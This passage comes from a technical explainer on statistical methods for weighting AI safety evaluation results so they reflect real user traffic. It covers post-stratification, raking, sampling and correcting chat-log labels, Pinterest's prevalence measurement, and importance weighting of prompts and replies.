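To correct for this, Truong and colleagues averaged the ten models' scores on each original prompt and used a clustering algorithm to group prompts of similar difficulty into ten strata. They then post-stratified each model's scores on the surviving rewrites, weighting each stratum by its share of the original benchmark.

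In a made-up example, a benchmark has two strata of 50 easy and 50 hard prompts, and 45 easy and 30 hard ones remain after rewriting. A model gets 90% of the remaining easy prompts and 40% of the remaining hard ones right. Its raw score is 52.5 out of 75, or 70%. Weighting the two strata equally, as in the original benchmark, gives 65%.

Truong and colleagues sorted prompts into strata using models' answers to the original prompts, then estimated results for the rewritten prompts. This avoids the circularity of sorting prompts by the same answers being evaluated. They also had original scores for the prompts that dropped out, so they knew each stratum's share exactly. They still had to assume that the dropped prompts in each stratum resembled those that remained.

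Their weights restore the mix of the original benchmark rather than the mix of real use. To match real traffic, a developer would have to run several older models on a sample of real requests and grade all the replies. This is possible but expensive, and simpler categories would probably achieve most of the same correction.

### Coarse and fine categories

The failure rate should be fairly uniform within each category, which favors small categories. Truong and colleagues found that writing style alone could change how well a model performed. Qwen3 32B, an open model from Alibaba, got 18% of the programming tasks right in the styles that suited it best and 12% in those that suited it worst. This is weak evidence about refusals, because it measures ability and the styles are a language model's imitations of people. But refusal rates probably vary at least somewhat among people who ask about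 painkillers.

Suppose half of the suite's 300 sensitive prompts are medical, and the assistant refused 21 of those 150 (14%) but only 3 of the other 150 (2%). In traffic, only a fifth of sensitive requests are medical. The refusal rate for sensitive requests is then

0.2 × 14% + 0.8 × 2% = 4.4%

instead of 8.0%, and the assistant wrongly refuses 110 sensitive requests per 100,000 instead of 200. The coarse category was misleading because two things were true at once: the halves had different failure rates, and the builders had mixed them in different proportions from the traffic. In general,

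error from a coarse category = Σ (test shareⱼ − traffic shareⱼ) × rateⱼ

where j runs over the parts of the category and the shares are within the category. Here it is 0.3 × 14% − 0.3 × 2% = 3.6 percentage points. If either difference is zero, so is the error, and splitting the category gains nothing.

Splitting a test set into more categories quickly leaves few prompts in each. Crossing 16 policy areas with three kinds of intent, seven languages and two products gives 672 cells, so a suite of 1,000 prompts would average fewer than two per cell. A cell with two prompts can only show a failure rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, and its error bars are very wide. Weidener and colleagues had only three tasks on making proteins more stable, and treated their findings for that task type as exploratory.

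A sensible compromise is to split a category only where evaluators have some reason to expect both differences. That reason should come from an earlier model's results or from knowledge of the subject. If evaluators draw boundaries around the new model's failures after seeing them, the differences they find will be mostly due to chance.

### Raking when only the totals are known

An operator may know the share of each language in its traffic, and the share of disguised requests, without knowing how many disguised requests are in each language. *Raking* estimates those combined shares by adjusting a starting table of languages and request types until its row and column totals match the known shares.

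The suite's 500 harmful prompts can be split by language. The operator expects 500 harmful requests per 100,000, of which 50 are disguised, as before, and 200 are not in English.

| | English | Other languages | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 320 prompts, 8 fulfilled | 80 prompts, 4 fulfilled | 450 |
| Harmful and disguised | 60 prompts, 9 fulfilled | 40 prompts, 11 fulfilled | 50 |
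| Total needed | 300 | 200 | 500 |

We start with the number of prompts in each cell. The top row adds up to 400 and should be 450, so we multiply both of its cells by 450/400. The bottom row adds up to 100 and should be 50, so we halve its cells. The rows are now right, but the English column adds up to 390 instead of 300 and the other column to 110 instead of 200, so we multiply the columns by 300/390 and 200/110. This makes the row totals slightly wrong, so we correct the rows again, then the columns, and repeat until the counts stop changing.

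| Step | Plain, English | Plain, other | Disguised, English | Disguised, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 320 | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Fix rows | 360 | 90 | 30 | 20 |
| Fix columns | 276.9 | 163.6 | 23.1 | 36.4 |
| Fix rows | 282.9 | 167.1 | 19.4 | 30.6 |
| Fix columns | 280.7 | 169.1 | 19.3 | 30.9 |
| Final | 280.8 | 169.2 | 19.2 | 30.8 |

The failure rates in the four cells are 2.5%, 5.0%, 15.0% and 27.5%. Multiplying them by the final counts gives 26.8 harmful replies per 100,000 requests, a harmful-compliance rate of 5.37%. Without the split by language, the rate was 4.7%. It is higher now because the assistant does worse in other languages, which make up 24% of the harmful test prompts but 40% of harmful traffic.

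Raking matches the known totals, but it takes the link between language and disguise from the starting table. In the suite, a third of the non-English prompts are disguised, compared with 16% of the English ones, only because the builders wrote them that way. If disguise were equally common in every language, the rate would be 5.15%. The known totals allow any rate from 4.75%, if every disguised request is in English, to 5.75%, if none is, so the choice of starting table matters little in this example. When the range is wide, even a small or old sample of real traffic is a better starting table than the test set.

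### Categories with traffic but no tests

Raking only multiplies the cells, so a cell that starts at zero stays at zero. If the builders had written no disguised prompts in other languages, the procedure would have counted every disguised request as English and, without warning, returned 4.75%, the lowest rate the totals allow. To prevent this, every kind of request found in traffic must have some chance of appearing in the test set, a condition statisticians call *overlap*.

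The best remedy for an empty cell is to write prompts for it and run them. If there is no time, the evaluators can merge the cell with a neighbouring one that they expect to have a similar failure rate, and disclose the merge when they publish.

They can also work out how much the gap could affect the overall rate. Suppose a tenth of harmful requests arrive as photographs of handwritten notes, which the suite does not cover, and the assistant fulfils 4.7% of the rest. If it fulfils none of the photographed requests, the overall rate is 0.9 × 4.7%, or 4.2%. If it fulfils all of them, the rate is 14.2%. The range is always as wide as the untested cell's share. Even an untested 1% of benign traffic could raise the over-refusal rate from 0.69% to 1.68%.

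The easiest option is to drop the empty cell and scale up the other weights so they add up to 1. This assumes that the assistant fails on untested requests as often as on tested ones, an assumption that can be badly wrong. Sheahan and Carroll used WildChat conversations to predict how often OpenAI's models would fail in ChatGPT. WildChat contains very little of the long, tool-using work that people now give to AI agents. For the six kinds of failure most closely tied to such work, the prediction errors were about 37 times larger than for the others.

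## Estimating each category's share of real requests

An operator estimates its request mix from a log of conversations. It has to decide what to count, draw a sample, label it and correct for the labellers' mistakes. For a rare category, an error at any of these steps can easily double or halve the estimated share.

### Requests, conversations or users

Suppose 1,000 people use a small assistant in one week. They hold 4,000 conversations and send 20,000 requests.

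| Unit | Total | With a sensitive request | With a harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 20,000 | 500 (2.5%) | 100 (0.5%) |
| Conversations | 4,000 | 160 (4.0%) | 10 (0.25%) |
| Users | 1,000 | 120 (12.0%) | 2 (0.2%) |

Many people occasionally ask a sensitive question, so the sensitive category's share looks largest when the operator counts users. Two people send all the harmful requests, 50 each, in long conversations, so the harmful category's share looks largest when the operator counts requests.

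A category's weight should be in the same unit as its failure rate. The invented suite measures refusals per request, so the right weight for sensitive requests is their share of requests, 2.5%. An evaluator who used 12% would expect 960 wrongly refused sensitive requests per 100,000 requests instead of 200.

Real figures show gaps of a similar size. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. For emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the estimates are 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. For suicide risk, they are 0.15% and 0.05%, but these two can't be compared because the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

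The sampling method can also change the unit from requests to conversations unnoticed. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, picked conversations at random and then one message from each. OpenAI sampled messages directly for its later statistics, which changed some of the shares, according to its *Download data and methodology*. In the example, suppose every request in the ten harmful conversations is harmful. Sampling one request per conversation would give 10 harmful requests in 4,000, or 0.25%. To recover the 0.5% share of all requests, the analyst weights each sampled request by the number of requests in its conversation.

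### Drawing the sample

The simplest design gives every request the same chance of selection, which is how Williams and colleagues sampled user turns from ChatGPT. It works well for common categories, but rare ones need many labels because few of them appear in a random sample, which is also why a random draw from traffic makes a poor test set. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain about five disguised harmful ones, and a count of five is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.02% to 0.12%. With 100,000 requests and a count of 50, the range narrows to between 0.036% and 0.064%.

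Those ranges assume that requests are independent, which they aren't if a few people send most of them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT* (a different study with the same main title), collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people. The average history held 162 conversations and the median only 60, so heavy users supply most of the data. In the small assistant's week, the usual formula gives a harmful share between 0.4% and 0.6%, even though only two people sent the harmful requests. A *cluster bootstrap* accounts for the dependence between requests from the same user. The analyst draws 1,000 users at random from the 1,000, allowing repeats, keeps all of each user's requests, recomputes the share, and does this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results runs from zero to about 1.2%. The dependence matters less in a sample of 100,000 messages from a service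 that handles billions, because few of the sampled messages come from the same user.

The operator also has to choose which period of traffic to use. Williams and colleagues used two weeks for GPT-5.4 and about three months for GPT-5. A long period evens out seasonal swings, such as those caused by exams, but recent traffic is probably closer to what a new model will receive. After seeing how much failure rates varied from week to week, they suspected that recent traffic would have been the better choice.

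Operators can get a more precise estimate from the same number of labels by sampling suspicious requests more heavily. Suppose a month's log holds a million requests, 5,000 of them harmful. An automatic classifier gives a high risk score to 20,000 requests, which include 4,020 of the harmful ones. The other 980 harmful requests are among the 980,000 with low scores. The operator has time to label 10,000 requests and draws 5,000 from each group.

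A high-score request had a 1 in 4 chance of selection, so it stands for 4 requests. A low-score request had a 1 in 196 chance and stands for 196. These are *Horvitz–Thompson weights*, one divided by the probability of selection. On average the labellers find 1,005 harmful requests in the first group and 5 in the second:

1,005 × 4 + 5 × 196 = 4,020 + 980 = 5,000

or 0.5% of the million. Without the weights the share would be 10.1%. The 95% margin is about 0.09 percentage points, against 0.14 for 10,000 requests drawn evenly, and nearly all of what remains comes from the five low-score requests. They are a nuisance, but an operator who labelled only the high-score group would miss a fifth of the harmful requests.

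Screening a log before labelling it carries the same risk. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, screened about 1.5 million interactions and kept 7.35% of them. Screening saves a lot of work, but the count omits any cases among the other 92.65% unless researchers also label a sample of those.

### Correcting for labelling errors

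Language models now do most of this labelling, and even a good one can badly misestimate the share of a rare category. Suppose 0.5% of requests are harmful, and a classifier flags 90% of the harmful ones (its *sensitivity*) and passes 99% of the benign ones (its *specificity*). In 100,000 requests, it flags 450 of the 500 harmful ones and 995 of the 99,500 benign ones. That is 1.445% of requests, nearly three times the true share, and more than two thirds of the flags are mistakes.

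Epidemiologists have the same trouble when they screen for a rare disease. If p is the share flagged and θ the true share, then

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, named after the two epidemiologists who published it in 1978:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above,

θ = (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00445 / 0.89 = 0.5%

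This recovers the true share exactly, but only because the example gives the exact error rates. In every row below, the classifier flags 1.445% of requests, and only the analyst's assumed specificity changes.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected share |
|---|---|
| 99.4% | 0.95% |
| 99.2% | 0.72% |
| 99.0% | 0.50% |
| 98.8% | 0.28% |
| 98.5% | −0.06% |

Sensitivity matters much less. If it were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected share would be 0.56%.

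Analysts have to estimate both error rates from requests whose true category they know. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give a variance that allows for this. Write se and sp for sensitivity and specificity, n for the number of requests sampled, and m and r for the numbers of known harmful and known benign requests used to check the classifier:

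variance = [p(1 − p)/n + θ² × se(1 − se)/m + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/r] / (se + sp − 1)²

With n = 100,000, m = 100 and r = 1,000, the 95% interval for the harmful share runs from −0.2% to 1.2%. The specificity term contributes 98% of the variance, so running the classifier on another million requests would barely narrow the interval. Experts would have to check many more benign requests instead. With 50,000 of them, the interval would run from 0.37% to 0.63%.

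Few validation sets are that large. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of product and film recommendations, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. That is reasonable for describing data but risky for a weight, because a category with zero weight is left out of the overall failure rate.

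A Bayesian analysis avoids impossible values by allowing only shares between 0 and 1. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) uses this approach to re-examine a disputed survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. The survey found 50 positive tests among 3,330 people, or 1.5%. After demographic adjustments, the original investigators put the infected share between 2.5% and 4.2%. But the test had also given false positives for 2 of 401 people known to be uninfected, which leaves its specificity quite uncertain. Allowing for that uncertainty, and without the demographic adjustments, Gelman and Carpenter got an interval from 0 to 1.8%, so nearly all the positives could have been false.

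Another method, PPI++, estimates the share from human labels and uses the classifier only to refine that estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the formula. Suppose people label 10,000 random requests and find 0.5% harmful, while the classifier flags 1.6% of those requests but 1.445% of a much larger sample. The human-labeled sample probably contained slightly too many suspicious requests, so the method lowers the 0.5% by a fraction of the difference between the two flag rates. The method doesn't need a separate estimate of specificity, but people still have to label enough requests to find some harmful ones.

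These corrections also need validation requests that resemble the traffic. OpenAI checked the classifiers behind its usage statistics against human labels on WildChat. The classifiers' error rates could well differ on current ChatGPT conversations, which are newer and come from other users.

### How Pinterest measures rare violations every day

Pinterest, the image-sharing site, combines steered sampling with model labelling to estimate how much of what its users see breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has run daily for over a year.

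Each image is weighted by its views, so an image with 10,000 views counts 10,000 times as much as an image with one, and an image that nobody saw doesn't count. An item's chance of selection is proportional to its views multiplied by a risk score from Pinterest's existing safety models. A small constant is added to the score so that any viewed item can be selected, even if its score is zero. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.

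Take two images with equal views and risk scores of 0.8 and 0.02. The first is 40 times as likely to enter the sample. To undo this, the estimator divides each sampled item's views by its probability of selection. Views appear in both numbers and cancel out, so each sampled item counts in proportion to one over its score, which is 1.25 for the first image and 50 for the second. The estimated prevalence is the total for sampled items that break the policy divided by the total for all sampled items. (Strictly, the Horvitz–Thompson version uses the chance that an item enters the sample at all. When the same item can come up twice, statisticians use the chance per draw, and call it the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator.)

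A language model that can read images labels each sampled item and gives a short reason, using a policy description that specialists have reviewed. Pinterest never uses the risk score as a label. Before it adopts a new measurement, staff compare the model's labels with a *gold set* of items labelled by policy specialists and with the majority votes of three human reviewers. Afterwards, people keep checking a random part of the daily sample, drawn with the same selection probabilities so that the error rates they find apply to what users see.

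These checks matter because models label differently. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6 found violations at a rate 14 percentage points below a single human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate was 4 points above. Switching between the two models could substantially change the measured prevalence even if nothing on the site had changed.

Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of views are violations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. Even so, Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected figure. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when labelling bias gets close to the smallest change the team wants to detect. The classifier in the earlier example, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a measured share of 1.445%, is far past the first threshold. Leaving a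 small, steady bias uncorrected works for a team tracking changes over time, but less well for an evaluator, who needs the weights themselves to be accurate.

At Pinterest, sampling by both risk score and views found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations in three policy areas as sampling by views alone, with the same number of labels. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each area and can typically detect weekly changes in prevalence of 5% to 6.5% relative to the usual level. Labelling with a model costs about 95% less than human review and takes less than a day instead of days or weeks. Pinterest keeps the prevalence confidential, so outsiders cannot check it.

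Dobi and colleagues ran some of their tests on simulated data, where they knew the true answer. Steering narrowed the 95% interval by about 46%. When they made the risk score much less accurate, the interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. When they steered harder, by raising the score to the fourth power, violations made up a fifth of the sample. However, the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with ordinary steering, because a few low-score items with very large weights dominated the result.

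An AI company could run the same system on its chat logs, with requests in place of views. The system would probably help least with disguised harmful requests, because a risk classifier tends to score them low.

### What outsiders can use

Researchers without access to logs depend on published data. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain full conversations that anyone can label. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's collection consists of chat histories that users donated. OpenAI has published monthly statistics under the name Signals, most recently in *Signals individual data* (2026). *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analyses conversations that Anthropic sampled from Claude.ai.

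| Source | Coverage | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | About 1 million chats, 2023–2024 | Users of the ordinary ChatGPT product; most long or tool-using work |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | About 1 million chats | People who would not try an unusual interface |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 chats from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, 2022–2026 | Other countries; anyone not on the paid-task site used for recruitment |
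| OpenAI, Signals | Messages from individual plans, July 2024 to September 2026 | Enterprise accounts; Codex, its coding agent |
| *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* | 249,834 Claude.ai chats, April–May 2026 | Claude Code and Cowork; chats that broke usage policies |

The public chat logs are the only sources here in which an outsider can look for harmful requests directly. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that LMSYS-Chat-1M, like WildChat, leans towards technical users. WildChat's conversations are also very short. In a random sample of about 100,000, Sheahan and Carroll found that around 67% had two user turns or fewer, and 3% were a single greeting. (Forecasts of failure rates made from WildChat have still been informative.)

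Donated histories come from the ordinary product instead of a special website, and can span years. But two thirds of the donors were men, the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil, and all of them did small online tasks for pay. Someone who had asked ChatGPT how to stalk a former partner would presumably not share that history for payment, so donated histories probably undercount such requests.

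Company statistics cover far more people but are least useful for estimating harmful requests. In the Signals data up to December 2025, OpenAI left out users who had opted out of model training or gave their age as under 18, along with deleted conversations and banned accounts. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* notes that the original study also omitted logged-out users. Excluding banned accounts probably removes some of the most persistent senders of harmful requests. The published topics, such as writing and technical help, also don't include a category for harmful requests. An evaluator could still use Signals to split ordinary requests by topic or to supply some of the known totals for raking.

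*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* has a similar gap. Before sharing the data, Anthropic removed the conversations that broke its policies, which were fewer than 5%. That upper limit is loose, at ten times the 0.5% share in the invented traffic.

### Whose requests the shares describe

Even a company's own estimates leave out part of its traffic. Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats (which ChatGPT does not save to the user's history) and traffic from employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex. They also dropped every conversation with a file attached because of technical limitations. They studied only the "Thinking" versions of the GPT-5 models, which reason before they answer.

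Category shares from such a sample describe individual users who allow data sharing and send no files. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates best represent this filtered traffic. The excluded traffic could have a higher or lower share of harmful requests. A person planning a crime has a reason to choose a Temporary Chat, but an accounting firm's enterprise account probably sends very few harmful requests.

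Suppose the sampled slice is 70% of all traffic and 0.5% of its requests are harmful. The overall harmful share is then 0.95% if 2% of the excluded requests are harmful, but 0.38% if only 0.1% are. An operator that isn't allowed to read the excluded conversations can usually still count them, so it can at least publish the fraction of its traffic that the estimated shares cover.

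## Weighting individual prompts when categories are too coarse

Splitting the suite's sensitive prompts into medical and non-medical lowered the estimated refusal rate for that category from 8.0% to 4.4%. The split changed the weight of each of the 300 prompts from 0.083 to 0.033 if it was medical and 0.133 if it was not. Splitting further by length or tone would soon leave only one or two prompts in each cell. *Importance weighting* instead estimates a separate weight for each prompt from its text.

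### The density ratio

Let p(x) be request x's share of traffic, q(x) the chance that the builders' way of writing prompts produces x, and f(x) the chance that the assistant fails on it. The failure rate in traffic is the average of f(x) with p(x) as weights. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) changes nothing:

Σ p(x) × f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x) / q(x)] × f(x)

The right-hand side is an average over test prompts, with each result multiplied by p(x) / q(x). Statisticians call this the *density ratio*, and it is the importance weight w(x) of the prompt. For n test prompts the estimate is

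weighted rate = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) × fᵢ

where fᵢ is 1 if the assistant failed on prompt i and 0 if it didn't. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) credits this use of the ratio to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000.

Post-stratification is the special case in which the ratio is the same for every prompt in a category. Dividing a category's traffic share by its test share gives the same prompt weights as before, such as 0.97 / 0.20 = 4.85 for each ordinary prompt and 0.005 for each disguised one. (The Horvitz–Thompson weights for sampling a log are also density ratios, up to a constant, but there the operator knows them because it chose the sampling probabilities.)

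The derivation uses the same f(x) for the test and for deployment, so it assumes that the assistant fails on a given prompt equally often in both. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, meaning that the mix of inputs changes but the response to each input does not. The assumption holds only if x includes everything that affects the reply, including the system prompt. Claude Fable 5.1 complied with harmful prompts about eleven times as often without a system prompt as with the one from claude.ai, and weights based only on the user's message would not account for that difference.

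### Turning a classifier's odds into weights

Most requests occur only once, so nobody can look up p(x). Estimating p(x) and q(x) separately and then dividing also works badly, because a small error in a tiny denominator produces a large error in the ratio. In *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman-Riesz regression*, Hines and Miles (2025) describe several ways to estimate the ratio directly. A common one, which they trace to work from 1998 onwards, needs only a classifier.

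The evaluator mixes the test prompts with a sample of real requests and converts each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A classifier then learns to estimate the probability c(x) that a text came from traffic. By Bayes' rule, its odds are the density ratio multiplied by the ratio of the two sample sizes, so

w(x) = (test prompts / real requests) × c(x) / (1 − c(x))

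Suppose the evaluator mixes the 1,000 test prompts with 9,000 real requests. About 8,730 of the real requests and 200 of the test prompts are ordinary. A classifier given only the category would assign every ordinary text a 97.8% probability (8,730 / 8,930) of coming from traffic. That corresponds to odds of 43.65. Dividing by nine, because there are nine times as many real requests as test prompts, gives 4.85, the same weight as before. A disguised text would get a probability of 4.3% and a weight of 0.005.

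A real classifier uses much more than the category, so it can give a bare request for a pancake recipe more weight than a long, carefully worded one. But the weights are very sensitive to its errors when the probability is close to 1. If it gave an ordinary prompt a probability of 99% instead of 97.8%, the weight would be 11 instead of 4.85. Its probabilities therefore have to be accurate, which is harder than correctly identifying where a text came from. A flexible classifier may also memorise which texts are tests, so the evaluator should train it without the prompts it will weight, for example by splitting them into five parts and weighting each part with a classifier trained on the other four.

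The classifier will also use differences that have nothing to do with safety. If real users skip capital letters and the test builders don't, any test prompt without capitals gets a large weight. When capitals have no effect on refusals, these weights make the estimate noisier without reducing its bias.

### Normalising and clipping

Exact weights average 1 over the test set in the long run, but estimated ones often don't. If every weight came out twice too large, the formula above would double the failure rate. *Self-normalised* weights avoid this by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

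self-normalised rate = Σ w(xᵢ) × fᵢ / Σ w(xᵢ)

If every weight is off by the same factor, the error now cancels, and the rate can't go above 100%. The estimate has a small bias, but it shrinks as the test set grows. For a rate over benign requests, both sums include only the benign prompts. In the suite this gives 6.85 / 995, the same 0.69% as before.

Normalising the weights doesn't limit the influence of a single prompt with a very large weight. Suppose 3% of traffic consists of bare greetings, but only one of the 1,000 test prompts is a greeting. Its weight is 0.03 / 0.001 = 30. If the assistant refuses it, that reply adds 3 percentage points to the estimated over-refusal rate. *Clipping* replaces every weight above a chosen limit with the limit. With a limit of 10, the refused greeting would add about 1 point. But greetings would then count as only about 1% of traffic, so the estimate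 would be too low if the assistant really does refuse them often.

A softer alternative is to raise every weight to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the choice of exponent as a trade-off between correcting more of the shift and limiting the variance that large weights add. The best exponent depends on things the evaluator doesn't know, such as how accurate the estimated ratios are. The table shows both methods applied to the benign half of the suite.

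| Weights | Ordinary prompt | Sensitive prompt | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.85 | 0.083 | 0.69% |
| Clipped at 1 | 1.00 | 0.083 | 1.33% |
| Square root | 2.20 | 0.289 | 1.73% |
| All equal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0% |

Both methods move the estimate from the traffic-weighted rate back towards the pooled one. Clipping at 1 works poorly here because it nearly doubles the estimate but only reduces the effect of one extra ordinary refusal from 0.49 points to 0.44. Clipping is worthwhile when a few prompts dominate the estimate. When the two samples are similar, it may not be necessary. *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) reweighted American census records to match a different age group without clipping, and the largest weight was only 4.73.

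### Predicting scores on new coding benchmarks

Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, tested prompt weights on programming tasks. Their method, BIS, predicts a model's score on a new benchmark from its results on old ones, so nobody has to write tests for the new tasks first. They used two sets of prompts, BigCodeBench (1,140 prompts) and HumanEval combined with seven of its variants (992 prompts), and used each set to predict the scores of four CodeLlama models on the other.

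BIS computes an embedding of each prompt and fits a separate neural network to each set, rather than using a classifier, to estimate how probable a prompt is in that set. The ratio of the two probabilities is the prompt's weight. BIS then clips the weights at their 90th percentile and rescales them to add up to 1. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that clipping can introduce bias.

The average error was 1.1 points out of 100 on CodeBLEU, which measures how closely generated code resembles a reference solution. It was 2.15 points on the share of tasks solved at the first attempt, which Shi and colleagues computed only for the smallest model. These errors are small, but that may be because the two sets had similar scores to begin with, and they don't report the error of an unweighted average for comparison.

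For linear regression, one of the methods the paper compared with BIS, the errors in the two directions are equal and opposite, at −2.2 and +2.2 points for the 13-billion-parameter model and −3.4 and +3.4 for the 34-billion one. Predicting each set's score with the plain average of the other would produce exactly this pattern. If that is what happened, the plain average was off by about 1.7 points, and BIS removed roughly a third of the error.

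Even that gain may be partly luck. Shi and colleagues tried five clipping limits and chose the 90th percentile after comparing the errors. With the other four, the average error on CodeBLEU was between 2.2 and 2.8 points, apparently worse than with the plain average. An evaluator forecasting a score that hasn't been measured yet can't choose the limit this way. Small samples can also produce large errors. With 100 prompts in each set, one prediction was off by 17 points.

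### Overlap

The overlap condition applies to individual texts as well as to categories, so q(x) must be above zero wherever p(x) is. If no test prompt resembles a request that users send, the sum has no term for that request, and reweighting the other prompts cannot supply one. Self-normalising makes the remaining weights sum to one, which hides the gap without filling it, as scaling up the other weights does for an empty category.

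Overlap is much harder to achieve for texts than for four categories. Hines and Miles note that overlap often fails when the data have many dimensions, and that even when it holds in principle, a finite sample may contain few or no observations where the target has many. Test prompts can also be easy to tell apart from real requests. A simple classifier in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) labelled only 14.8% of a set of test prompts as resembling deployment. Rewriting the prompts raised the share to 26.4%, so rewording can create some of the overlap that reweighting can't provide.

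The classifier method breaks down well before overlap disappears. In an example from *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021), with two round clouds of points that barely touch, the classifier's ratios were clearly wrong even though its mathematical form was right for the data. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that, across such a gap, increasing the sample size exponentially reduced the error only linearly. It instead builds a chain of intermediate distributions and estimates the ratio between neighbours. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) also uses intermediate distributions. These methods can improve the estimated ratio, but they don't add test results in regions where the suite has none.

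A failure of overlap can be hard to spot in the weights. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) studied language models that judge whether an answer is correct and state their confidence. They tested whether a correction to those confidence scores, learned on one task, would carry over to another, such as from maths problems to summaries. Their classifier used the words in each question to tell the two tasks apart, and typically did so perfectly. Yet the clipped weights were almost equal, and weighting left the average error unchanged at 0.362.

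Presumably every old question looked about equally unlike the new task, so all of them got similar tiny weights, which rescaling brought close to 1. Anyone who checked only for extreme weights would have seen nothing wrong. Afrin and Shihab also ran the method on artificial data that did overlap, where it cut the error from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did. A programming mistake is therefore an unlikely explanation. Each transfer used only 24 old questions and 16 new ones, so a classifier trained on more text might have found some overlap.

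Evaluators can increase overlap by describing each text with fewer numbers. *Fisher Random Walk* (2025) reduced question embeddings to six numbers and reweighted model comparisons on clinical questions to match college medicine questions. The reweighted results were close to the results on the actual college medicine questions. For another topic, whose embeddings differed more from the clinical ones, the reweighted results differed noticeably from the actual ones.

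Describing each prompt with fewer numbers requires a stronger assumption. With six numbers, the evaluator assumes that prompts with the same six values have the same average failure rate in the test set and in traffic. Post-stratification describes each prompt with a single label, so the evaluator must assume this about all prompts that share a label.

### Weights on replies instead of prompts

Other work uses the same identity to reweight a model's replies while keeping the prompts fixed. That work addresses a different problem, because its weights don't reflect what users ask.

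*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to estimate how often a model gives a harmful reply to a particular prompt. If the model does so once in 10,000 tries, a test with 500 replies will most likely find no harmful ones. Angell and colleagues instead sample from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful replies more often, and weight each reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. If the copy gave the harmful reply once in ten tries, 500 samples would contain about 50 of them, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate would be 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original model's rate.

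This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It also avoids the two main difficulties of weighting prompts. The researchers can compute the probability of every reply from the models, so they don't have to train a classifier to estimate the ratio. They can also guarantee overlap by mixing some of the original model into the altered copy. Both require access to the model's internals, and there is no comparable way to compute the probability that a user will send a given request.

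The two uses of weights can be combined. A test with one reply per prompt records f(x) as 0 or 1, and sampling many replies gives a much better estimate. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it produced only its most likely reply. With 10,000 randomly sampled replies per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Wording also made a large difference. Rephrasing a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the chance of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Weights based on meaning would be almost the same for the two versions. Angell and colleagues leave estimating frequencies over everyday prompts to future work.

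Weights on replies can also suffer from poor overlap. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, took 4,961 prompts from a public chatbot site and Llama 3.3 70B's replies to them. They tried to rank five model configurations by reweighting those replies, without using the replies that the other configurations wrote. For the same model with a modified system prompt, the raw weights were so uneven that the *effective sample size* (the number of equally weighted replies that would give the same precision) was only 0.6% of the actual number. A smoothing procedure raised this to 95.4%.

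The rankings were still no better than chance, with 47% of pairs in the right order. For the three configurations that differed from the original in model or instructions, only 19% to 49% of the logged replies were typical of what the configuration would write. Smoothing had made the weights more even without adding any of the missing replies. The weights also contained other errors, since even an exact copy of the original model had an effective sample size of 26% instead of nearly 100%.

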